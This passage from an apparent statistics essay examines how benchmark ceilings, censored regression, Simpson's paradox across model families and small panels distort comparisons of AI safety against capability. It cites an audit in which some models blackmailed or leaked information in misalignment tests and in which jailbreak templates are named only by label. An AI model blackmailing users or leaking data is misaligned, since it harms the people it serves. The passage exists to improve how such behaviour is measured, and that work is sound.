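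The missing ceiling may not explain the whole rise, because the new templates also changed what the test measured. A model that resists a role-play prompt may still follow an instruction about how to word its answer. Within the three-template test, the adjusted correlation was +0.44 for AIM, +0.62 for the agreeable opening and +0.70 for the ban on refusal phrases. The ban alone gave nearly as high a correlation as the score averaged over all three templates.

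Ties at the ceiling probably explain only part of the difference. If two scores are equally related throughout their range, giving the top 11 of 19 models the same rank lowers their rank correlation by about 10%. That would turn +0.72 into +0.65, about a third of the drop to +0.50. The rest could come from the content of the new templates, from averaging out noise, or from chance. When Wang and colleagues resampled the developers, the 95% interval around +0.72 ran from +0.17 to +0.97.

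### A ceiling on the capability test

When a capability test is too easy, models of different ability get the same score and therefore the same predicted safety. The residuals then include any difference in safety that comes from the models' real difference in capability. In the next example, all five models are exactly as safe as their true capability implies, with a slope of 0.6, but the highest possible score on the capability test is 80.

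| True capability | Capability score | Safety score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 42 | +1.4 |
| 40 | 40 | 54 | −0.7 |
| 60 | 60 | 66 | −2.8 |
| 80 | 80 | 78 | −4.9 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | +7.1 |

The line predicts 82.9 for both of the strongest models, so they look 12 points apart in safety when they should look equal. The fitted slope of 0.71 is too steep, whereas random noise in the capability score would have made it too flat. If the trend sloped downward, the strongest model would look worse than it should instead of better.

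Split-half reliability is a poor way to detect this problem, because large differences among the weaker models keep it high for the whole panel. Adding questions of the same difficulty doesn't help much, since the strongest models will get nearly all of those right too.

### Which capability tests have saturated

GPQA Diamond, which supplies half of the audit's capability score, no longer separates the strongest models. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, updated on September 1, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is first with 95.45%, and 17 models are within about three points of the top. On 198 questions, a score of 94% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 17 scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so chance alone could account for differences of this size. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

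Three of the 17 models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1) have the same GPQA score, 93.43%. Fable 5.1 costs about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 3.6 Flash. Price is a poor measure of capability, but with a difference this large, Fable 5.1 is probably the more capable of the two. A trend based on GPQA would still predict the same safety score for all three.

The 18 models that completed the audit's three main benchmarks scored from 28% to 77% on GPQA, according to the developers' published figures, so this problem doesn't undermine the audit's own results. It would arise if somebody applied the same capability score to current frontier models.

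Top scores on other familiar tests are also near the maximum. The top three scores on Vals AI's *MATH 500* leaderboard, also discontinued, were 96.4%, 96.2% and 96.0% in January 2026. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from its index when the best scores had reached 90.1% and 96.88% respectively. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the same problem in many classic reasoning tests in science, mathematics and coding.

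For a broader count, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anybody can reach. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the standard error of that gap:

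saturation index = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. It was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. It tended to be higher for older benchmarks, though that trend was modest. It was lower for benchmarks with more questions. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, but only four benchmarks were private.

The count of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root, so a 500-question test is treated as if it had about 22. For MATH-500, where the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%, this gives an index of 0.92. The ordinary standard error would give 0.14, which falls in their "low" category, even though the gap between those scores would still not be statistically significant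 by the usual standard. When they used the full number of questions for all 60 benchmarks, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near a ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, had an index of 0.99 with top scores of about 79%. The leading models may have been equally good at its tasks, or the test may have missed differences between them. Akhtar and colleagues point out that faulty questions can also make scores level off below 100%, as when SWE-bench Verified rejects working solutions. An analyst checking for a ceiling should therefore look for scores clustered at the top of the panel, even if they are well below 100%, as well as for perfect scores.

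### Why the logit scale doesn't help

Near 100%, the logit scale magnifies chance differences between scores as much as real ones. On a test of 100 questions, going from 50 to 51 right answers raises the logit by 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.70, so one lucky answer at 98 has nearly 18 times the effect of one at 50. The standard error of the logit is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)) for n questions and a proportion p, which on this test is 0.20 at 50% and 0.71 at 98%. Ordinary least squares gives every model the same weight, so these noisy scores can tilt the trend.

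A score of 100 out of 100 has no finite logit. One common fix adds half a point to both the count of right answers and the count of wrong answers, which gives a logit of 5.3. Another caps the proportion at 99.9%, which gives 6.9. If the trend predicts 4.5, the residual is +0.8 with the first fix and +2.4 with the second. The first fix also depends on the length of the test. On a test with 44 tasks, like AgentHarm, it gives a perfect score a logit of 4.5, so the residual is zero.

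A better method is to fit the trend to the number of right answers, using a statistical model that allows for chance in each count. This method can handle perfect scores because it allows for an AI model getting every question right even if its long-run pass rate is below 100%. On a 100-question test, an AI model with a long-run pass rate of 98% has a 13% chance of a perfect score, and one with a rate of 97% has a 5% chance. But the method can't distinguish between two AI models that both got every question right.

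### Floors

Weak models can reach the bottom of a test in the same way. If the trend predicts a safety score of 3%, a model can't score more than three points below that, however unsafe it is.

The floor of a capability test is often well above zero. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25% on average, and GPT-3.5 scored 30.56% on Vals AI's version of GPQA Diamond. Rescaling so that guessing counts as zero gives a score of about 7%, with a standard error of about 4 points, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The trend predicts about the same safety for two models near this floor, even if one is much more capable. If safety rises with capability, the weaker model will look less safe for its capability than it is.

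A model can also get a higher safety score because it is too weak to complete the test's tasks. AgentHarm gives a model a worse score for each part of a harmful task that it completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score (0.89) among the 18 models that completed the audit's three main benchmarks, and the second-lowest published GPQA score. It may have refused more often than the others or tried and failed, and this score can't show which.

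### Censored regression

Statisticians call a score censored when they know only that the true value is at or beyond some limit. The standard method for censored scores is the Tobit model, which James Tobin introduced in 1958. *High-dimensional Censored Regression via the Penalized Tobit Likelihood* (2022) explains that ordinary least squares gives biased slopes when the outcome is censored, and that collecting more data doesn't remove the bias.

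In a Tobit model, each safety test has an underlying score S* that can go beyond the limit:

S* = a + βX + error, where the error is normal with standard deviation σ

The observed score is S* when S* is below 100, and 100 otherwise. The analyst finds the values of a, β and σ that make the observed scores most probable. A model that scored 92 contributes the probability density of S* at 92 to the likelihood. A model at the ceiling contributes the probability that S* is at least 100, which is Φ((a + βX − 100)/σ). Adding a lower limit handles floors in the same way.

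A Tobit model fitted to the eight models in the first table gives a slope of about 0.6, the true value. Leaving out the three perfect scores gives a slope of 0.49, because it removes the safer model at a capability of 70 and keeps the ordinary one. *Type I Tobit Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for Censored Outcome Regression* (2022) warns of the same bias in estimates of treatment effects that use only the uncensored cases. Omitting models at the ceiling of the capability test is less likely to bias the slope. Without the two saturated models in the second table, the other three give a slope of exactly 0.6, though the strongest models then have no residuals.

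A Tobit model corrects the trend but not the residuals of AI models with perfect scores. At a capability of 90, it predicts an underlying score of about 111, so we know only that each of the two perfect scorers has a residual of −11 or higher. We can't tell from the scores which of them had the better training.

The method also requires a straight trend in S*, normal errors with the same spread at every level of capability, and a limit that the analyst knows. *Clipped Matrix Completion* (2018), which develops another approach to ceiling effects, criticizes Tobit models for requiring such strong assumptions about the distribution. When half the models are at the ceiling, as in the single-template jailbreak test, the analyst has little data for checking the upper half of that distribution. On a test of pass-or-fail questions, an underlying score of 111% has no direct meaning, except as a guess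 about how the model would do on a harder test.

Comparing Tobit and least-squares estimates is a useful way to check whether a ceiling matters. *The As-If Machine* (2026) does this for two experiments on whether personalized AI scenarios change people's views on policy. In the first, fewer than 1% of answers to the question on the health research budget were at the top of the scale, and the estimated effect was 0.12 with least squares and 0.13 with Tobit. In the second, the treatment raised the share of people giving the maximum answer by 7 to 11 percentage points on each of seven questions, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the least-squares ones. If the two methods disagree by a large amount, that is a reason to look for a harder test rather than only report the Tobit estimate.

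### Harder questions and matched tests

Harder questions provide information that researchers have to assume when they use a Tobit model. Adding them is also more efficient than adding more questions of the same difficulty. At the usual 5% significance level, distinguishing a model that scores 98% from one that scores 99% takes about 1,100 questions. If harder questions lowered both models' logits equally, so that the models scored about 41% and 59%, about 60 questions would be enough.

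That calculation assumes that the harder questions measure the same thing, and they may not. The jailbreak templates had different correlations with AgentHarm, and a capability test can likewise measure something different when it is made harder. Epoch AI suggests that new reasoning benchmarks give up at least one of four traditional features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading and human experts outperforming models. A benchmark that adds images is harder for current models partly because it tests vision, so a safety trend based on it would adjust for a different kind of capability. A very hard test can also leave the weaker models in the panel with scores at its floor.

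To test models that differ widely in ability, an analyst can give each model questions matched to its ability, so that it gets about half of them right. Because each model then takes a different test, the raw percentages can't be compared until the analyst estimates the difficulty of every question on a common scale. The usual method is item response theory, which estimates the chance of a right answer from the model's ability and the question's difficulty. In its simplest form, it assumes that the questions have the same order of difficulty for every model. If a developer trained its models heavily on one topic, this assumption would fail, and their scores would depend on which questions they were given.

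## Opposite trends within and across model families

The examples so far fit a single trend to all the models in a panel. Real panels mix models from several developers, and safety may change with capability differently in each developer's models. Models that share a developer, base model or training recipe form a family. The pooled slope is fitted to all the models together, and a within-family slope is fitted only to the models of one family. The two slopes can have opposite signs, and then a model from the safer family can have a lower residual than a model from the less safe one.

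### A reversal in six models

Suppose a panel contains two families of three models each. There is no noise in either score.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Pooled line predicts | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 40 | 60 | 57 | +3 |
| A2 | 50 | 55 | 61 | −6 |
| A3 | 60 | 50 | 65 | −15 |
| B1 | 60 | 80 | 65 | +15 |
| B2 | 70 | 75 | 69 | +6 |
| B3 | 80 | 70 | 73 | −3 |

Within each family, safety falls by five points for every ten-point rise in capability, a slope of −0.5. The pooled slope is +0.4 because family B is both more capable and safer on average. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that it is more common than people think, and most likely when researchers use data about a whole population to draw conclusions about its subgroups, or the other way round.

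The residuals make A1 look six points safer for its capability than B3. But A3 and B1 have the same capability, and B1 scores 30 points higher. Since the two families' lines are parallel, this gap is 30 points at every level of capability. Extending family A's line to B3's capability of 80 gives a safety score of 40, whereas B3 scored 70. Using ranks instead of scores doesn't help, because the pooled rank correlation is +0.41 even though it is −1 within each family.

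The pooled slope is a weighted average:

pooled slope = w × between-family slope + (1 − w) × within-family slope

The between-family slope is the slope of a line through the families' averages. Family A averages 50 on capability and 55 on safety, and family B averages 70 and 75, so this slope is 1. The weight w is the share of the variance in capability that lies between families. The squared differences between the capability scores and their overall average of 60 add up to 1,000, of which 600 comes from the difference between the family averages, so w = 0.6. The pooled slope is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4.

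The pooled slope depends on which models are in the panel. If the families had the same averages but each spanned 40 points of capability instead of 20, w would be 0.27 and the pooled slope would be −0.09. The slope would change sign even though each family still followed the same line.

Reversals like this occur in real data on language models. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether how similarly a model represents two African languages predicts how well a skill learned in one carries over to the other. For finding names in text, the rank correlation was +0.60, +0.37 and +0.51 within the three models, but −0.18 when all 396 combinations of model and language pair were pooled. The model with the highest average similarity had the lowest average accuracy, which reversed the pooled trend.

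The paradox also affects research on which properties of a neural network predict its accuracy on new data. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) analyses models from a public contest on this question. One type of metric worked well across all the models but could do poorly among networks of the same depth, while another type did the reverse. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022) lists the paradox among the known flaws of such comparisons. It tests 28 metrics separately on well-tuned models, on one model at different stages of training, and on one model trained with different settings.

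### How the pooled line hides part of a family's advantage

An analyst might try to measure family B's advantage by averaging each family's residuals. Family B averages +6 and family A averages −6, a difference of 12 points, but the real gap is 30. The slope of the pooled line accounts for the other 18 points.

To see where they went, let G be 1 for models in family B and 0 for models in family A. The safety scores then follow

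S = a + γG + βC

with γ = 30 and β = −0.5. Leaving G out of the regression changes the fitted slope to β + γd, where d is the slope from regressing G on capability. Here d is 0.03, so the pooled slope is −0.5 + 30 × 0.03 = 0.4, as before. Let Δ be the difference between the families' average capabilities, which is 20. Their average safety scores differ by γ + βΔ, and the pooled line predicts a difference of (β + γd)Δ. Subtracting gives

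difference in average residuals = γ(1 − dΔ) = γ(1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variance in capability that lies between the two families, the same quantity as w. Here the result is 30 × (1 − 0.6) = 12.

The within-family slope β cancels out of the formula, so the loss can occur without a reversal. It would still be 18 points if safety rose with capability in both families. It can also occur without noise, and adding more models from the same two families won't reduce it. The loss is zero if the families have the same average capability and nearly total if their capability ranges are narrow and far apart. In an earlier example, a safety method added 10 points to every model in the upper half of an evenly spread panel. Only 2.5 of those points showed up in the residuals because three quarters of the variance in capability lay between the two halves.

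Putting family and capability into one regression, known as analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), recovers the full 30 points. It works because it removes the effect of capability from both safety and family membership, whereas the two-step method removes it only from safety. *DeepNull models non-linear covariate effects to improve phenotypic prediction and association power* describes the same mistake in genetics, removing a covariate's effect from the trait but not from the gene. In the six-model example, regressing G on capability leaves residuals of +0.1, −0.2 and −0.5 for family A and +0.5, +0.2 and −0.1 for family B. Regressing the safety residuals on these gives a slope of exactly 30.

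Researchers in other fields have criticized the two-step method for decades. *On the misuse of residuals in ecology* (2001) reports that 8% of the papers published in the *Journal of Animal Ecology* in 1999 compared groups by testing their residuals from a regression. It objects that the slope is not the one ANCOVA would use, that the test overstates the error degrees of freedom, and that the residuals violate the test's assumptions even when the original scores satisfy them. It recommends never using such a test in place of ANCOVA. Freckleton (2002), in a paper with the same main title, criticized using residuals in place of multiple regression.

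The method has also been common in accounting, where researchers estimate a company's normal accounting entries and treat the residual as a sign of manipulation. Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018) show in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables* that the method can produce false positives and false negatives, and that the size of the bias depends on the correlations between the predictors. Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024) warn more generally in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* that authors may say they controlled for a variable when they did not.

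With two families, the formula can only shrink the gap between them, but with three or more it can create a gap where none exists. For example, a third family might have capability scores of 20, 30 and 40 and safety scores of 70, 65 and 60, which lie exactly on family A's line. Adding this family makes the pooled slope 0.1, and the average residuals become +2 for the new family, −10 for family A and +8 for family B. The new family then appears 12 points safer than family A for its capability, although both families' models lie on the same line.

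An analyst could instead compute residuals with the within-family slope of −0.5. The two families' average residuals would then differ by the full 30 points, but an ordinary significance test would treat the estimated slope as known. If the safety scores contained noise, the correct standard error of the gap would be 1/√(1 − R²) times the one from that test, or about 1.6 times here. The families overlap at only one level of capability, so the comparison depends mostly on extending each family's line beyond its data.

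### Trends within six developers

ANCOVA in its usual form assumes that every family has the same slope. A recent audit offers some evidence on whether that holds for safety. Six developers in its extended panel had at least four models with capability scores, and Wang and colleagues, who ran the audit, calculated the rank correlation between capability and safety across each developer's models.

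| Developer | Misalignment safety | Jailbreak safety | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.71 | +0.67 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.59 | +0.64 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.60 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Qwen | −0.90 | +0.80 | 5 |
| Mistral | −1.00 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | −0.14 | +0.26 | 30 |
| All models pooled | −0.16 | +0.34 | 40 or 41 |

More capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic were more likely to avoid blackmail and leaks, while more capable models from the four other developers were less likely to. The direction of the trend can also depend on the test. Qwen's more capable models did worse on misalignment tests but better on jailbreak tests.

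The groups are so small that chance could produce any one of these correlations. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings will match or exactly reverse each other one time in 12. Mistral's −1.00 is therefore not significant at the 5% level, and neither is any other within-developer correlation in the table. Some developers' models also cover only a narrow range of capability or safety. Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on safety, so their correlations may depend on differences of a point or two.

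The weighted average for misalignment is −0.14, almost the same as the pooled −0.16, and the two jailbreak figures are also fairly close, so the table doesn't show Simpson's paradox on average. But the pooled figure hides how the trends differ between developers. A correlation of −0.16 suggests that capability hardly matters, but it could also result from strong opposite trends that cancel out. Distinguishing these explanations would require larger families.

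If the slopes really do differ, the safety gap between two developers' models depends on capability, so a comparison has to specify the capability level. Suppose that at a capability of 50, one developer's models score 50 on safety and gain half a point for each extra point of capability, while another's score 70 and lose half a point. The second developer's models are 20 points ahead at a capability of 50, level at 70 and 20 points behind at 90. With four models per developer, statistical tests for unequal slopes would detect only the largest differences.

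Differences between developers at similar capability are easier to see than trends within each developer's models. o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had nearly the same capability score, but their misalignment safety scores were 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19. Wang and colleagues adjusted the safety ranks for capability and compared the seven developers with at least three models each. Developer differences accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation on misalignment and 57% on jailbreaks, using a measure that adjusts for the number of groups. Leaving out one developer at a time gave ranges of 27% to 39% for misalignment and 41% to 69% for jailbreaks.

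This comparison is also a two-step analysis of residuals, so the pooled trend may have distorted it. The distortion is probably small on average, because the pooled and within-developer correlations are similar, but it could be larger for a developer whose models are unusually strong or weak. The auditors also warn that the differences may not come from the developers' safety work, since the capability score covers only static knowledge.

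### When the choice of capability test decides which family looks better

Two model families can fall on different lines because the test on the horizontal axis suits one of them better. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found a clear case in image recognition. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned internet photographs. The shifted test was ImageNet-V2, a re-collected version of ImageNet's test set.

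When they plotted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 against accuracy on ImageNet, each group of models formed its own straight line on the logit scale, and the YFCC line was higher over most of the range. The YFCC models therefore seemed to have greater effective robustness, the equivalent of the residual for image classifiers. When the researchers replaced ImageNet on the horizontal axis with a test set made from YFCC photographs, the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher, so those models seemed more robust, although no model's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 had changed.

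To see how this happens, suppose accuracy on the shifted test is always the average of a model's accuracies on ImageNet and YFCC, minus five points. One model scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% on YFCC, and another scores 50% and 70%. Both get 55% on the shifted test. Judged by ImageNet accuracy, the second model looks robust because it gains five points on the shifted test, while the first loses 15. Judged by YFCC accuracy, their positions are reversed. Each model looks robust when the reference test is unlike its training data, because its low score on that test makes the prediction for the shifted test too low.

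Shi and colleagues' remedy is to use both reference tests at once. Where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two tests, the new baseline is

logit(predicted shifted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

This is a plane instead of a line, and the residual is calculated from it as before. To estimate the plane, they also trained models on mixtures of the two datasets, which gave many combinations of x and y. They repeated the comparison with LAION, another collection of captioned images. The table shows average effective robustness over four shifted tests.

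| Comparison | Training data | One reference test | Two reference tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet (36 models) | −1.6 | +0.1 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC (13 models) | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet (37 models) | −5.1 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION (14 models) | +6.0 | 0.0 |

Adding the second reference test improved the fit most for LAION models on ImageNet-R, a test of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. ImageNet accuracy alone accounted for 22% of the variance in scores, and the two reference tests together accounted for 98%. The plane also predicted scores well for models that weren't used to fit it. Downloaded models trained on LAION had an average effective robustness of +22.6 points with one reference test and +1.3 with two, though they still scored 7.5 points above the prediction on ImageNet-R.

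Earlier papers reported that CLIP, the captioned-image model, stood out above the ImageNet trend. CLIP is highly accurate on shifted images, but these results suggest that part of its distance from the trend may arise because ImageNet accuracy understates the ability of a model that never trained on ImageNet. Shi and colleagues couldn't check this for OpenAI's original model because their method requires knowing each model's training data, which OpenAI didn't release.

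Adding a second reference test can also remove real differences in robustness. The gap between a model's ImageNet and YFCC accuracies largely indicates which dataset it was trained on, so including both tests is similar to including a term for the model's family. If training on captioned photographs made models more robust in proportion to their share of the training data, the plane could account for that benefit too, leaving it out of the residuals. The near-zero averages are consistent with the groups being equally robust, but they don't rule out this alternative.

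### Families of language models with different strengths

The same problem could affect safety residuals if language model developers specialize in different abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* provides some evidence that they do. It applied principal component analysis to the scores behind Epoch's 39-benchmark capabilities index. The first component had positive weights on a wide range of benchmarks and explained about half of the variance, so it looks like general capability.

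The method makes the second component uncorrelated with the first. Its largest positive weights were on tests of agents that use computers or do office work, and it had negative weights on two visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI's author considers the pattern consistent with Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

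This component was only borderline significant when compared with components found in random data. Many benchmark scores were also missing, so Epoch AI filled each gap using scores from the five most similar models. Models from one developer are often similar, so this step may have exaggerated the family pattern.

If the pattern is real, an analyst could change which developer looks safest by changing the capability test. Suppose a Claude model and an OpenAI model have the same safety score, and safety rises with capability. A trend based on advanced mathematics would predict less safety for the Claude model and so give it the higher residual, while a trend based on computer use would give the OpenAI model the higher residual. Averaging many benchmarks only reduces the problem, because the average still depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the analyst includes.

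An analyst could follow Shi and colleagues and predict safety from two capability scores, such as one for knowledge and one for work as an agent. For agent safety tests, this would improve on the knowledge-only composite of Wang and colleagues, but it is harder to do well with language models. Shi and colleagues had over 100 models in each comparison and trained many of them specifically to separate the two accuracies they used as predictors. A panel of 20 chat models whose knowledge and agent scores rise together would give very uncertain estimates of the two slopes.

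### Which slope to subtract

The pooled, within-family and between-family slopes all correctly describe the same data, and the right one to use depends on the question. The pooled slope is suitable for predicting the safety score of a model whose family is unknown, provided the model comes from a similar mix of families. In the six-model example, someone who knows only that a model scored 80 on capability should predict a safety score of 73.

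Once the family is known, the within-family slope gives a better prediction. For an upcoming family B model with a capability of 90, the family's line predicts a safety score of 65, whereas the pooled line predicts 77. A company considering an upgrade within family B needs the first figure.

The between-family slope measures whether developers with more capable models also tend to have safer ones. It includes the effects of anything else that differs between developers, such as their budgets and safety policies, so we can't conclude from it that capability makes models safer. Its precision also depends on the number of families rather than the number of models. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), a study of debates between language models, reduced its data on 14 models to averages for seven families. After adjusting for the models' initial accuracy,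 the correlation between its two main measures was +0.77, but with only seven data points this is weak evidence (p = 0.088).

A strong trend between groups with no trend within them isn't necessarily an error. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compared, across languages, how faithfully language models' written reasoning reflects the way they reach their answers. On average, reasoning was more faithful in languages where the models were less confident, with a correlation of −0.97. Among questions within a language, the correlation was −0.01. The paper argues that a cause operating on whole languages, such as a lack of knowledge in some of them, should produce this pattern. Likewise, if a developer applies one safety policy to all its models, the policy's effect will appear as a difference between families and not as a trend within them.

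Within-family slopes can also mislead about how capability affects safety, because a developer's newest models usually differ from its older ones in safety training as well as capability. OpenAI's correlation of +0.59 could mean that capability makes its models safer, or that its recent models received better safety training. Psychologists have a similar problem when they study change in individuals. *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* points out that understanding how a person changes requires repeated measurements of that person, and that comparisons between people may not show it. For AI models, the nearest equivalent is a series of checkpoints from one training run, or models of several sizes with identical safety training.

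### Family intercepts and multilevel models

The simplest way to estimate a within-family slope is to give each family its own intercept in the regression. In the six-model example, this produces two parallel lines with a slope of −0.5. Each intercept uses one degree of freedom. A family with only one model does not affect the slope estimate, because its intercept fits that model exactly and its residual is always zero.

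A multilevel model treats the families' intercepts as draws from a common distribution. It pulls each one towards the average, and pulls harder when the family has few models. Suppose the true intercepts have an SD of 8 points and models vary around their family's line with an SD of 6. If the slope is known, the estimated family effect is the average distance of the family's n models from the overall line, multiplied by

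n × 8² / (n × 8² + 6²)

If a developer has only one model and it is 10 points above the line, the factor is 0.64 and the estimated family effect is +6.4. If the developer has four models that average 10 points above the line, the factor is 0.88 and the estimate is +8.8.

The basic multilevel model assumes that a family's intercept is unrelated to its average capability. Families A and B violate this assumption, since the more capable family is also the safer one. If the intercepts had an SD of 10 and models varied around their lines with an SD of 5, the fitted slope would be −0.34 instead of −0.5, because some of the difference between families would leak into it. The usual solution is to include two capability terms:

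S = a + β_W × (model's capability − family average) + β_B × family average + family effect + error

The coefficient β_W is the within-family slope and β_B is the between-family slope. If the two estimates are close, a single slope is probably adequate. Analysts can also let the slope vary by family. But the audit's panel has only four to eight models from each of six developers, which would provide very little information about how much the slope varies.

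All of these methods make noise in the capability score more harmful, as adding the release date to the regression did. In the running example, if three quarters of the variance in true capability lies between families, the reliability within families is only 0.5, and the estimated within-family slope falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The estimated between-family slope falls less, to about 0.56 with four models per family, because averaging over a family's models cancels much of the error. An analyst could easily mistake the gap between 0.3 and 0.56 for a real difference between families, although the true slope is 0.6 at both levels.

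The flattened slope also biases comparisons between families. Suppose two families differ by 20 points in average capability and are equally safe for their capability. If the true slope is 0.6 and the within-family estimate is 0.3, the more capable family gets a false advantage of (0.6 − 0.3) × 20 = 6 points. With the pooled slope of 0.48, the false advantage would be only 2.4 points. Family intercepts therefore remove one bias but enlarge another, and an analyst who uses them needs to correct for the reliability within families rather than the higher reliability of the whole panel.

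### When the family effect is the safety work

A more basic objection to removing family effects is that it can hide the benefit of a safety method, because developers usually apply the same methods to most of their models. If family B's developer found a training method that added 30 points to each of its models, the whole benefit would be in that family's intercept. After the analyst subtracted the family lines, all six residuals would be zero, and the most successful safety method in the panel would not show up. Residuals from family lines can show only whether a model is safer than other models in its family.

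This is a good reason to report the intercepts as results instead of treating them as a nuisance. In the example, family B is 30 points safer at equal capability, and no model departs from its family's line. Someone ranking developers would use the first result, and a developer deciding which of its own models to study more closely would use the second.

But the intercept can't automatically be attributed to safety work, because it also includes the effect of anything else the family's models have in common. The capability test may underrate them, the automatic grader may give higher scores to their style of answer, or they may refuse anything that looks risky. Most models in the audit rarely refused harmless prompts, which is evidence against the last explanation, but the other two are harder to rule out. A second capability test and a second grader would help, because a real safety advantage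 should remain when either one changes.

The results also depend on how families are defined. Grouping models by developer puts a company's old and new safety methods into one intercept, so an improvement between generations shows up in the residuals or the slope. Grouping them by generation moves the improvement into the intercepts but leaves fewer models in each group. When one company fine-tunes another's model, an analyst could reasonably assign the result to either company. If the safety work happened during fine-tuning, grouping by base model shows its effect as a difference within the family, while grouping by the fine-tuning company puts it in the intercept.

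## Small and selected sets of models

The audit's within-developer correlations came from four to eight models each, too few to rule out chance. Pooling models from all the developers gives a larger panel, but 20 or 40 models are still few, and they aren't a random sample. The small number makes the trend uncertain, and the way the models were selected can also bias it in one direction. Adding more models chosen in the same way doesn't correct that bias.

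### How far a correlation can move by chance

In the audit by Wang and colleagues, an apparent trade-off between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety disappeared with more models. Specificity is the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels as safe. Early in the audit, when seven models had results on both benchmarks, its rank correlation with AgentHarm safety was −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognizing harmless behaviour were more likely to carry out harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

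To get an approximate interval for a correlation r, an analyst converts it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models, then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts back. The 95% interval is about −0.94 to +0.22 for the seven models and −0.45 to +0.48 for the 18. The first interval includes zero, so the seven models never established a trade-off. The second still allows a moderate relation in either direction.

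The auditors also drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. In a quarter of these sets, the correlation had an absolute value of at least 0.5. Unrelated rankings of seven models would produce a correlation this strong about as often.

| Models | Standard error when the true correlation is near zero | Smallest correlation significant at 5% | True correlation needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
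| 7 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 18 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Power is the chance that a study finds a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. With 18 models, the audit had 80% power only for correlations of 0.62 or more, and its power to detect a correlation of 0.4 was about 35%. Raising that to 80% would take about 47 models, more than the extended panel contains. Low power also exaggerates the effects that get reported. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study of 18 models can find it significant only when chance raises the estimate to 0.47 or higher.

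Studies of whether benchmarks agree with each other often use panels of this size. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) introduced software for testing agreement. Another version of the work, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, analysed over 40 benchmarks and found that overlooked choices of method can change the results significantly. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites the team's advice to use at least ten models and uses 15. According to the table above, a study with ten models can reliably detect only very strong agreement.

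A correlation between two tests can use only the models with scores on both, which may be far fewer than the panel contains. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* includes pairs of benchmarks with only five models in common. With five models, a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level only if the two rankings match exactly or are exactly reversed. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) describes a collection of scores for 83 models on 49 benchmarks, with 33.8% of the cells filled. If the gaps were random, two benchmarks would share nine or ten models on average. The paper calls this collection "estimation-limited" because its benchmarks have too few models in common to estimate their correlations well.

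### The uncertainty of one model's residual

An analyst who fits a trend to a panel and then tests a new model gets a residual with a variance of

σ²(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

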